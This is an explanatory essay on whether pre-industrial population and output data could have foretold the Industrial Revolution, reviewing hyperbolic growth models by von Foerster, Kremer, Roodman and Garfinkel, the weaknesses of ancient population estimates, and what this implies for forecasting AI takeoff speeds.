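# Did growth before 1750 foretell the Industrial Revolution? A test case for forecasting AI takeoff

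## Growth, acceleration and what counts as a forecast

The Industrial Revolution was the change, beginning in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, from economies based on farming and handwork to economies based on coal, machines and factories. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether earlier growth foretold it, that is, whether someone in 1700 with good figures for world population and output up to that year would have expected what came next. Nobody had such figures then, but scholars have since reconstructed them, often from thin evidence, and some have tried to forecast as if from 1700.

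The usual measure of output is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. The rates below follow from estimates that David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compiled in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

| Period (CE) | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time at that rate |
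|---|---|---|
| 1–1500 | 0.08% | about 830 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | about 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | about 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | about 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | about 33 years |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% | about 18 years |

Before about 1800, extra output mostly went to supporting a larger population. In these estimates, average annual income, in 1990 dollars, rose only from $467 in AD 1 to $658 in 1700. By 2019 it had reached $9,663.

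Whether growth before 1750 foretold the Industrial Revolution matters to people who forecast the effects of AI, because some of them expect AI to speed up the economy at least as much as industry did. If growth had been accelerating for thousands of years before 1750, another acceleration would continue the pattern, and the long record might help to date it. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes no side, but points out that a sharp departure from the trend would suggest that new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy by themselves. In that case, a forecaster who watched only the economic totals could miss the next such change too.

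AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far greater capability or economic effect. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows, and only the impact could appear in GWP. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, calling them fast if they take minutes to days, moderate if they take months or years, and slow if they take decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff the world would see years of extraordinary growth before growth reached 100% a year.

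This kind of takeoff is better called "gradual" than "slow", because it could be over at an earlier date than an abrupt one that starts later. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes this objection to "slow". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects output growth to stay near 5% a year, with no gradual acceleration, and then everyone to die within seconds.

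Christiano's test can be applied to the past by replacing one year with any number of years n, and four years with 4n. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts found only two periods in which world output doubled in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years: between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By that standard the Industrial Revolution was gradual, because a slower doubling came first. But that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it, since people living through a slower doubling may attribute it to good harvests or recovery from a plague.

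### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth rate is the yearly change in a quantity as a share of its size. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current rate, and for low rates it is about 70 divided by the rate in percent. Under exponential growth the percentage rate stays constant, and so does the doubling time. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as a power of the quantity's size. Both kinds of growth can be written in one equation:

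dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here y is population or output, t is time, s is a positive constant and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. If B is 0.5, it has to be four times as large to grow at twice the rate.

For any B above zero, the equation implies that the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount, sB, every year. Starting from a size y₀, the solution is therefore

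y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

Because y^(−B) falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(sB), and y becomes infinite. This date is the finite-time singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must fail by then and may fail long before.

The doubling times show how the economy can reach infinite size on a definite date. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last one. If the first takes 1,000 years and B = 1, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to only 2,000 years. With B = 0.5 the sequence runs 1,000, 707, 500, 354 and so on, and the total is about 3,400 years. Most of that time passes during the early, slow doublings. After ten doublings, the economy is about a thousand times its original size, some 3,300 years have passed, and only about a century remains.

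The same algebra gives the time left until infinity as one divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 0.2% a year, close to the world's rate between 1500 and 1700, infinity is 500 years away if B is 1 and 1,000 years away if B is 0.5. Someone in 1700 using this equation with B = 1 would have correctly expected growth to speed up. But they would have expected it to reach about a third of one percent a year by 1900, when the actual rate was around six times that. These inputs are illustrative, and a different B would give a different answer, but the example shows why whether the data could have been used to predict a speed-up at some point is a separate question from whether they could have been used to predict its date and size.

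### Rival pictures of the long record

In the simplest picture, growth accelerates steadily because more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* calls this loop a reasonable though ambiguous match for the past data. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) checks the picture against the evidence and names it the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. "In proportion" means B = 1. A smaller positive B would still give acceleration and a singularity, only later.

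The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead treated history as a short series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly exponential growth, each with its own typical doubling time. Hunting, farming and industry were three such modes. In the simplest version, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and total growth is the average of the two rates weighted by their shares of output. If the old economy grows at 0.1% a year and the new part, with 1% of output, grows at 3%, the total grows at 0.13%, a difference too small to detect in any premodern record. About 160 years later, the new part makes up half of output and the total grows at more than 1.5%, although neither part has accelerated. Someone with separate figures for the new part could have forecast this rise, but the totals alone would have provided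 very little evidence of it.

In Garfinkel's more modest alternative to Hanson's series, growth stepped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. This account does not imply that another step is due.

Roodman kept the acceleration but added random shocks. In the informal version of his equation, the growth rate is s·y^B, plus a constant for steady loss or gain, plus a random shock at every moment. Because a shock changes the size of the economy, and size affects later growth, early luck compounds. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, Roodman imagines a history in which the wheel arrives a thousand years sooner and later breakthroughs snowball. A stochastic model like this gives a probability distribution over possible futures, so the output of 1820 can't simply refute it. We can only ask how far out in the distribution that figure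 lies.

### Three tests of a growth model

The claim that earlier growth foretold the Industrial Revolution could mean that a single curve fits the whole record, including the industrial era, that a curve fitted only to earlier data correctly forecasts what followed, or that such a curve forecasts it better than a rival model does. These claims are easy to confuse.

In Roodman's graph of GWP since 10,000 BCE, output climbs along a nearly straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations. Nobody in 1700 could have drawn this graph, because its horizontal axis counts the years remaining until 2047 on a logarithmic scale, and that date comes from a model Roodman fitted to data through 2019. The values of s and B also depend on the modern era, since 74 of the 98 output figures in his series from 10,000 BCE date from 1820 or later. Even in the thinned-out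 version he prefers, with one figure per decade after 1950, 12 of the 36 do, and he gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of the newest. The good fit does show that a short formula can describe a great deal of history. But because the curve was fitted partly to industrial-era data, its agreement with those data can't show what the earlier figures implied.

Roodman saw the circularity and ran an out-of-sample test. He refitted his model at each date using only earlier observations, then compared its forecasts with what came later. The figures for the first century of the Industrial Revolution were high relative to the forecasts. The test bears directly on whether earlier growth foretold the Industrial Revolution, because it gives the model only what a forecaster at the time could have used. A model can also get the direction of change right in such a test but miss its date and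 size.

Without a fitted model, it is hard to agree even on whether growth was speeding up. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) judged from Roodman's series that world output in 1700 still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. A commenter disagreed, noting that annual population growth had risen from 0.14% in 1000–1500 to 0.39% in 1500–1700 in the United Kingdom, and from 0.09% to 0.18% worldwide. Kokotajlo answered with another series for world output, in which growth was faster just before 1350 than just before 1700. He argued that an observer could therefore have attributed the earlier speed-ups to recovery and noise until the figure for 1700 came in, but he then partly conceded the commenter's point.

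How much growth appears to accelerate depends on where one divides the record. In the table above, growth more than doubles between the first row and the second. But if the first row is split at the year 1000, Roodman's figures give 0.04% a year before that date and 0.17% after it, so the 0.19% of 1500 to 1700 looks unremarkable.

Hindsight can also influence a properly run out-of-sample test. A scholar who stops the data at 1700 still chooses the form of the equation, and people began fitting hyperbolic curves to world population only after they had seen the industrial era. The early figures are also modern reconstructions. For most dates before 1500, Roodman had no direct estimate of income per person and assumed that it moved with population.

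We also need to compare a forecast with an alternative. Almost any model that allows for acceleration will do better on world history than constant exponential growth, since nobody disputes that the growth rate rose. Garfinkel observed that Roodman mostly made this comparison, whereas Garfinkel himself compared hyperbolic growth with a single step up in the growth rate. Doing better than constant growth shows only that the rate changed, so we need the comparison with a single step to learn whether the change continued an older trend.

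In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ran such a contest on modern total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. They compared an exponential model, in which each expected gain is proportional to the level already reached, with an additive model, in which the expected gain does not grow with the level, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls. They found that the additive model gave useful long-term forecasts and that the exponential model, the standard assumption in growth theory, did not.

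Comparing how closely rival models fit the data is less reliable, because a model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, has an advantage. Christiano raised this in a reply to Garfinkel. A series of three exponentials has many more parameters than continuous acceleration, so it should fit the record better even if it is wrong, and a close fit is weaker evidence for it. Testing forecasts on unseen data removes much of that advantage, since extra parameters let a model match accidents in the old data that won't recur in the new data. But there was only one Industrial Revolution to forecast, so a model that did well on it may have been lucky.

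## Population curves that reach infinity: von Foerster in 1960 and Kremer in 1993

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* a formula for world population that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The formula, a hyperbolic curve, closely matched about two thousand years of population estimates. Unlike any reconstructed forecast from 1700, it can be tested on data that nobody had seen when it was published.

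### The 1960 equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. In the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well, the growth rate falls as numbers rise, and the total levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population may have a higher growth rate than a small one. They wrote this as

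growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants to estimate. The exponent 1/k is the scale effect B. Roodman points out why contact between people matters here. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact at all. Growth that speeds up with size requires people to affect one another, for instance by copying inventions.

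The three collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, so the bracket holds the number of years left. An exponent of 0.99 means that B is about 1.01, and the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error was about 7%. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, which comes to 34 years in 1960 and ten years in 2007. (The published fraction is 0.445, but the fitted constants imply 0.504.)

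Von Foerster's team gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Roodman suspects that the team chose the date informally and then fitted the other constants around it.

The team also claimed that with this equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They did not print the calculations. Even if the claim is right, Elizabeth's margin runs from 1917 to 2137, so her forecast would have allowed for population growth in 1900 of anything from 0.4% to almost 6% a year. The actual rate was about 0.8%. Her advisers would have known to expect faster growth but would have had very little idea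 how fast it would be.

### The forecast and the count

The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with later estimates. The estimates up to 1960 come from the series that the economist Michael Kremer used to test a similar equation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and those for 2000 and 2020 come from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
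|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1700 | 580 million | 610 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula is 44% below Kremer's estimate for AD 1 and 30% below his estimate for 1000, so the 7% error depended partly on the estimates that von Foerster's team had collected. For 1700 the formula comes within 5%, but its constants were estimated from data up to 1958, so only the last two rows test it as a forecast.

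The curve's failure did not show in the population totals until the 1990s. Population ran ahead of the curve for decades and was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and the predicted date, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise judges that the formula held until the 1990s. But someone who tracked the growth rate could already have seen the curve failing in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, population grew 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, while the formula required 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%.

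The predicted date has now passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts world population at about 8.3 billion, which agrees with the United Nations' 2024 projection for the year. The formula gave that number for 2004. It is still wrong after allowing for the 5.5-year margin, because a curve that reached infinity in 2032 would put today's population at about 33 billion.

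Von Foerster may not have meant the forecast seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, a way to urge people to limit their numbers before finite resources did. The text supports this account. Von Foerster and his coauthors wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold population steady. The forecast's failure therefore hardly counts against von Foerster's judgement, but it does count against the inference many later readers have drawn from curves of this kind, that a formula which fits two thousand years will probably fit the next fifty.

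### Kremer's loop

Kremer supplied the economic theory that von Foerster's team lacked, building on a model by the economist Ronald Lee. It starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Better technology then feeds a larger population, which produces still more inventions.

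To turn this loop into an equation, Kremer first assumed a Malthusian economy, in which population growth soon absorbs any extra output and income per person stays near subsistence. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this as the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory: better technology made people richer only for a while, and in the end made them more numerous. With the amount of land fixed, output Y depends on technology A and population p:

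Y = A · p^α

The exponent α lies between zero and one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is A · p^(α−1). If population always adjusts until this equals subsistence income, p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Kremer's other assumption concerns ideas. The growth rate of technology is g · p, where g is the inventiveness of the average person. Putting the two together gives

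growth rate of p = (g / (1−α)) · p

This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Both assumptions are necessary. Without the Malthusian one, better technology could make people richer without adding inventors, and there would be no feedback loop.

The value of B depends on how new ideas build on old ones. Kremer's simple version assumes that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, a possibility Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, B falls to α, or about two-thirds. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect acceleration under a fairly wide range of assumptions, but no date for it, because nobody can work out B or g from theory alone.

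### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Most came from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, with estimates for earlier dates from archaeology and for later dates from the United Nations. For each of 37 intervals, Kremer compared the population at the start with the growth rate over the interval. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth per year, and the fitted line passed very close to zero growth at zero population, as the theory requires.

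In a more flexible version, Kremer estimated the exponent, B, from the data. Using figures up to 1960, just before world fertility began to fall, he obtained 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, a result Roodman also reports. These data decisively reject constant exponential growth.

They are much weaker evidence about when population would reach infinity. Kremer advised taking the exact estimates "with a grain of salt", and they vary with the weighting and the period covered. The figure of 1.22 comes from a regression that gives longer intervals more weight. Without the weights B is 0.91, and if the unweighted data run to 1980 it is 1.43. Starting from the growth rate of the early eighteenth century, about a third of one percent a year, population would reach infinity in 330 years if B is 0.91 and in 210 years if it is 1.43. The true uncertainty is probably larger. Roodman objects that Kremer's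 method adds a random error to each interval's growth, although a shock early in an interval changes everything that follows, so the method may make extreme outcomes look too unlikely.

A bigger difficulty, for anyone asking what the record implied before 1750, is that later data largely determine the slope of Kremer's line. Twelve of the 37 intervals begin in 1750 or later, and they have this influence because they cover more than four-fifths of the range of population sizes. The line's errors in the distant past hardly affect the slope, because growth rates then were so small. In 4000 BC, with 7 million people alive, the line implies growth of about 0.004% a year, while the estimate in the series is 0.07%, nearly twenty times as fast.

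Kremer anticipated the objection and argued that the trend was older than industry. Average growth was below 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The middle figure combines a very slow beginning with a much faster later stretch, which makes the acceleration look steadier than it was. From 4000 BC to AD 1, growth in the same series averaged 0.080% a year, slightly more than in the sixteen centuries after AD 1, when the population was far larger. On these estimates, growth rose sharply in the early millennia of farming, then stayed roughly level on average until 1600. It was faster after 1400, partly because the population was recovering from the Black Death. Garfinkel later refit the curve to early data alone, which addresses this weakness.

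Kremer also tested for a structural break at 1800, meaning a change in the relationship between population and growth. The test found no break in the full series to 1980, but it did find one in the data up to 1960, which produced the estimate of 1.22. Kremer thought that research might have become more productive around 1800, or that a group of related inventions had arrived together. Either explanation gives considerable support to the view that the Industrial Revolution departed from the trend, since a forecaster using Kremer's equation in 1700 would have had the wrong constant for the growth that followed.

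### Regions cut off by the sea

One of Kremer's tests uses no industrial data. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world, and the people on either side lost contact for thousands of years. If these regions all started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and so, on Kremer's theory, more inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations. The last column of the table gives the densities Kremer calculated from the model after setting its one free constant to match the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia).

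| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four surviving regions would rank in the same order by technology as by size only one time in 24.

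This is good evidence that size mattered before industry, but it covers only a handful of regions, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model is much worse at predicting amounts. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density, and it would match the Old World's density only if population affected growth more than six times as strongly as in Kremer's regression on world population. Kremer acknowledged both mismatches and suggested several causes, including underestimates of the population in 10,000 BC. Someone who ran this test in 1500 would have had reason to expect growth in the Old World to keep speeding up, but no reliable way to predict the timing.

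### Graphs without an Industrial Revolution

Later writers applied the same idea to output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots the doubling time of world output against its size on logarithmic scales. Hyperbolic growth appears on such a graph as a straight line, and the points lie roughly along one, with a B between 0.5 and 0.75. The output figures come from the economist Brad DeLong (1998), whose population estimates match Kremer's for most of the record, so the graph rests largely on the same evidence, with rough guesses at income per person added.

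The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar graph, with the years remaining until 2020 along the bottom, and the Industrial Revolution wasn't visible on it. Alexander credited Christiano with the idea that industry left total output on its old curve and only changed the effect of growth, from feeding more people to making people richer. Alexander suggested that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have drawn the line and seen that it reached infinity around the early twenty-first century.

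But both graphs are circular in the same way as Roodman's, because the line and its B rest partly on industrial data that did not exist in Roman times. Even with a modern B, the projected dates vary. AI Impacts calculated that growth between AD 1 and 500 pointed to infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late twentieth century.

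Logarithmic scales also make large errors look small. The fastest growth rate in DeLong's series is about 100,000 times the slowest, so a century in which output grows three times as fast as predicted appears only slightly off the line. For someone living through that century, the error is the difference between an income that doubles in a lifetime and one that hardly changes.

In Alexander's graph, growth leaves the line around 1960, but that depends partly on the choice of 2020 as the end point. When a reader redrew the graph with 2050 or 2100 instead, the most recent points bunched together close to a straight line. AI Impacts avoided this problem by putting the size of the economy, rather than time, on the horizontal axis, and still found that growth fell well behind the trend during the twentieth century. That slowdown is a problem for Roodman's model too.

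### The demographic transition

Population stopped following the curve because richer people no longer had more children. In Kremer's fuller model, this can follow from the loop itself. Families can raise only so many children, a limit missing from the simple version, in which population jumps at once to whatever number the food supply will support. As technology improves faster and faster, population growth eventually falls behind, and income per person starts to rise. At first, richer families have more surviving children. Beyond some level of income they choose to have fewer, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and partly because they spend more on educating each child.

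The demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones, cut the loop at a single point. More ideas still meant more output, but more output no longer meant more people. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020. In 1960 von Foerster's team had called for roughly this, halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. By 2026, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity had probably fallen below replacement, the births needed to keep population steady in the long run.

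None of this refutes Kremer's account of earlier centuries, when more food still meant more people. Kremer did not forecast the transition either, since world population growth had already been slowing for about two decades by 1993. The episode shows that a hyperbolic curve can raise a false alarm even when, as in 1960, the fit is close, the trend is two thousand years old, and the growth rate is still rising.

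A forecaster at the time could have worked out that the formula would eventually fail. It required the population's doubling time to fall to twenty years by 1987 and ten by 2007, and AI Impacts notes that doublings much faster than this would take radical changes in fertility. The forecaster could have used this limit on fertility to estimate roughly when the formula must fail, but not to rule out a population explosion before then. AI Impacts also suggests that the limit might matter less for output if machines could replace human labour, because the number of workers would no longer depend on births.

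The regional figures held better clues. In Kremer's data, Europe's population grew by 0.4% a year between 1925 and 1950 and India's by 1.2%. War explains some of the gap, but birth rates in the richer countries had been falling for decades, and the same could happen elsewhere as incomes rose. The world total did not show this change because the populations of poorer countries were growing faster.

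## Garfinkel's test: the same curve fitted only to pre-industrial data

Kremer's line gets most of its slope from the industrial era, which no forecaster in 1700 could have known about. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel fitted the same kind of curve to earlier data alone. He started in 10,000 BC, ended the data at successive dates, and checked each time whether growth had clearly risen with population. For end dates up to about 1750, it had not risen enough to rule out plain exponential growth. But most of the figures he used are guesses, so the value of the result depends on who made them and how.

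### Where the ancient figures come from

Most countries held no census before the nineteenth century. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, describes three ways to estimate earlier populations: genetic differences among living people, the quantity of surviving bones, tools and pots, and educated guesswork. Newberry judges the first two too unreliable or too patchy to give world totals, so estimates of those totals depend on guesswork.

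McEvedy and Jones (1978), in *Atlas of World Population History*, made most of the guesses that Kremer used, and they were open about guessing. They assured readers that "we haven't just pulled figures out of the sky. Well, not often," and explained that they left out words such as "about" and "perhaps" because too many of them make tedious reading.

McEvedy and Jones started their estimate for 10,000 BC from gorillas, which live at a density of about one per square kilometre. Early humans also ate meat, and meat-eaters must be scarcer because most of the energy in food is lost at each step of the food chain. McEvedy and Jones therefore put human density at a tenth of the gorilla's, and noted that Aboriginal Australians had lived at similar densities. They estimated the early human range at 68 million square kilometres and assumed a quarter of it was habitable, which gives 1.7 million people.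 By 10,000 BC humans had also reached the far north, Australia and the Americas, and the climate had improved, so McEvedy and Jones more than doubled the number, to about 4 million.

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. This is probably McEvedy and Jones's summary of the effects of early farming. They wrote that crops covered too little land to matter much before 5000 BC. They thought population then grew by nearly half in a thousand years, doubled in each of the next three millennia, and doubled again in the 500 years after 1000 BC, when the Iron Age began in Europe and the Near East. Starting from 5 million people in 5000 BC, these growth rates imply later populations of about 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 million. Kremer has 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. A regression on Kremer's data for these millennia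 is therefore fitted to growth rates that McEvedy and Jones thought likely.

The later figures rest on more evidence, but often not much. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021; published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023) called the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones's figures for Burma go back to 400 BC, but the oldest source they mention is a count of houses in 1783. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and assumed exactly the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries. Errors in separate estimates would partly cancel in a world total, but errors from copying one mistaken growth rate across countries would not.

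Guinnane also found that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Kremer's theory uses population as a measure of technology, so the argument is partly circular where it relies on figures estimated this way.

Agreement between the series is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the compilers borrowed from one another. According to Newberry, McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates that were already decades old. The economist Angus Maddison, whose historical population and income figures many researchers use, filled gaps after 1500 with figures from McEvedy and Jones and drew on them extensively for earlier dates. Jean-Noël Biraben collected published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past."

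Kremer repeated his regression on series by the ecologist Edward Deevey and two other compilers, John Durand and Colin Clark. He got similar results and concluded that errors in one source had not produced his finding. But McEvedy and Jones had compared their totals with earlier ones and wanted them to be consistent, which Guinnane thinks largely explains why the series agree.

Population estimates are uncertain even for the centuries just before industrialization. In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) traced the modern consensus on world population after 1650 mainly to one scholar, Walter Willcox. They think his work was probably biased by his wish to show that European expansion had made population grow in the seventeenth century.

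Estimates of world output have these problems and more. Newberry explains that DeLong compared population growth in Kremer's series with Maddison's estimates of income per person since 1820, then used the relationship to infer income for all of earlier history. Output in AD 1 is therefore a guess at population multiplied by an income inferred from guesses at population growth, so a false acceleration in the population figures would enter the output figures twice. DeLong also calculated a version using Maddison's assumption that income stayed near subsistence until 1500. Newberry rejects that version because it assumes most of the answer. Neither version is much of an independent check on the population record.

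### How errors can create or hide a trend

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate researchers use to reconstruct past land use, includes error ranges. In *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (2017), Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues based the ranges for version 3.2 partly on published estimates and partly on their own judgement.

| Date | Estimated population | Error range | Implied limits |
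|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4.4 million | ±95% | 0.2–8.6 million |
| AD 1 | 232 million | ±75% | 58–406 million |
| 1700 | 592 million | ±25% | 444–740 million |

They also gave ranges twice as wide, which for AD 1 would extend below zero. HYDE isn't independent of the older work either, since Klein Goldewijk and colleagues took most of their pre-1950 figures from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other compiler. Klein Goldewijk (2025) has since released version 3.4 in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2024)*.

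HYDE 3.2 and the atlas differ widely at early dates, although Newberry describes them as essentially identical apart from some added data. HYDE has 19 million people in 5000 BC, while Kremer has 5 million. The difference changes how growth appears to have developed.

| Period | Annual growth, Kremer's series | Annual growth, HYDE 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004% | 0.029% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.071% | 0.050% |
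| AD 1–1500 | 0.061% | 0.052% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.181% | 0.081% |

HYDE shows the same early rise and long level stretch as Kremer's figures. The two series differ most between 1500 and 1700. Someone in 1700 would have seen growth roughly triple over that period in Kremer's figures, but rise by a little more than half in HYDE's.

An error in a single population estimate could account for the longer trend. Kremer's figure for AD 1, 170 million, is at the bottom of the range of published estimates that Klein Goldewijk and colleagues collected. If it is too low, it makes growth look too slow before AD 1 and too fast afterward. Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that an error of a factor of 1.5 would be enough to matter. In Kremer's series, growth averages 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.061% from then until 1500. If the true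 population in AD 1 was 255 million, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed after AD 1.

Compilers can also introduce a trend when they fill gaps. If they have population figures for 1000 BC and AD 1 but none in between, the easiest approach is to assume a constant percentage growth rate. A regression on the filled-in data will then include several periods in which population rose but its growth rate didn't, which looks like evidence that the scale effect is zero. Kremer noted that such interpolation would work against his theory.

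McEvedy and Jones let a curve guide their population estimates. Guinnane reports that they defended their figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted well on the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed everyone accepted. They also thought history moved in cycles, with population rising after major improvements in technology and then levelling off. A statistical test on their figures may therefore reflect these beliefs rather than how population actually grew.

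### Adding the observations one at a time

Garfinkel's regression used the hyperbolic equation, in which world population P grows at a rate of a · P^B, where B is the scale effect. He calculated the growth rate between each pair of successive population estimates, then found the values of a and B that best fit the relationship between growth rate and population. He started with only the earliest observations and added later ones one at a time up to the modern era, estimating a and B again each time. At each stage he also checked the confidence interval for B, which is roughly the range of values reasonably compatible with the data so far.

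The estimated exponent was significantly below 1, but it was not significantly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. On data up to 1700, the interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Each time population doubles, the growth rate falls by about 13% if the exponent is −0.2, stays constant if it is zero, and rises by about 41% if it is 0.5. A forecaster relying on this regression in 1700 could not have confidently predicted whether growth would slow, hold steady or speed up.

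Even the most favourable exponent, 0.5, would not have predicted the size of the change. Population in Kremer's series grew 2.8-fold between 1500 and 1850. With that exponent, this increase should have raised the growth rate by about 70%, from 0.18% a year in 1500–1700 to about 0.3%. Population actually grew 0.6% a year in the half-century after 1850.

The result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion in Scott Alexander's *1960* that a Roman economist could have predicted infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. In Kremer's figures, growth fell from 0.14% a year between 500 and 200 BC to 0.06% over the next two centuries, and to zero between AD 200 and 400, so a Roman who extrapolated from recent experience would have expected stagnation.

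The choice of weights matters because the estimates are unevenly spaced, and a growth rate averaged over 5,000 years should be less affected by passing shocks than one averaged over fifty. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was significantly above zero for most of the record, though still below 1. But this result depended mainly on one observation, the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without it, the exponent again did not become significant until roughly the Industrial Revolution. That observation comes from the gorilla calculation for 10,000 BC and the assumption that farming hardly affected world population for the next 5,000 years.

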